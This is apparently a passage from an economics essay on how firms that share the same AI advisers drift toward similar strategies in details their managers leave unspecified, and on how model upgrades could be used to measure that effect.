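The less managers specify when they consult an AI adviser, the more people outside the firm influence its choice among viable strategies. Developers do so through the way they train the model, and business writers through the text developers use for training. An employee may also affect the choice by the order in which they type two options. Most of these people don't know that they are helping to choose the firm's strategy.

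Firms that use the same AI advisers use less of the viable set, but the set itself doesn't shrink. A manager who notices this can take a choice back by specifying what the firm wants. That takes time and attention, which managers were often trying to save by using AI, so it makes most sense for choices that the owners care about or that set the firm apart from its rivals. A shoe company, for example, has little reason to specify how its invoices look.

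To find out how far sharing AI advisers has made firms in an industry choose alike, researchers would need to know which model each firm used, which decisions its managers left to the model, and what the firm did before and after it began using AI. Just comparing firms that share an adviser with firms that don't could mislead, because firms that are already similar may choose the same adviser.

Upgrades offer a better test because when a developer replaces its model, the advice changes for all its customers at about the same time, even if nothing has changed in their markets. If those firms then changed their prices or products in the same direction, while competitors using a different model did not, the new model would be the likely cause. The firms' later profits would help to show whether the new strategy was better or only more widely used.

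If Burtch's explanation also holds for firms, such data should show them becoming more alike first in details that managers seldom specify, such as the wording of job advertisements or the terms of a refund policy. Their product lines and customers should stay different as long as managers keep choosing these themselves.
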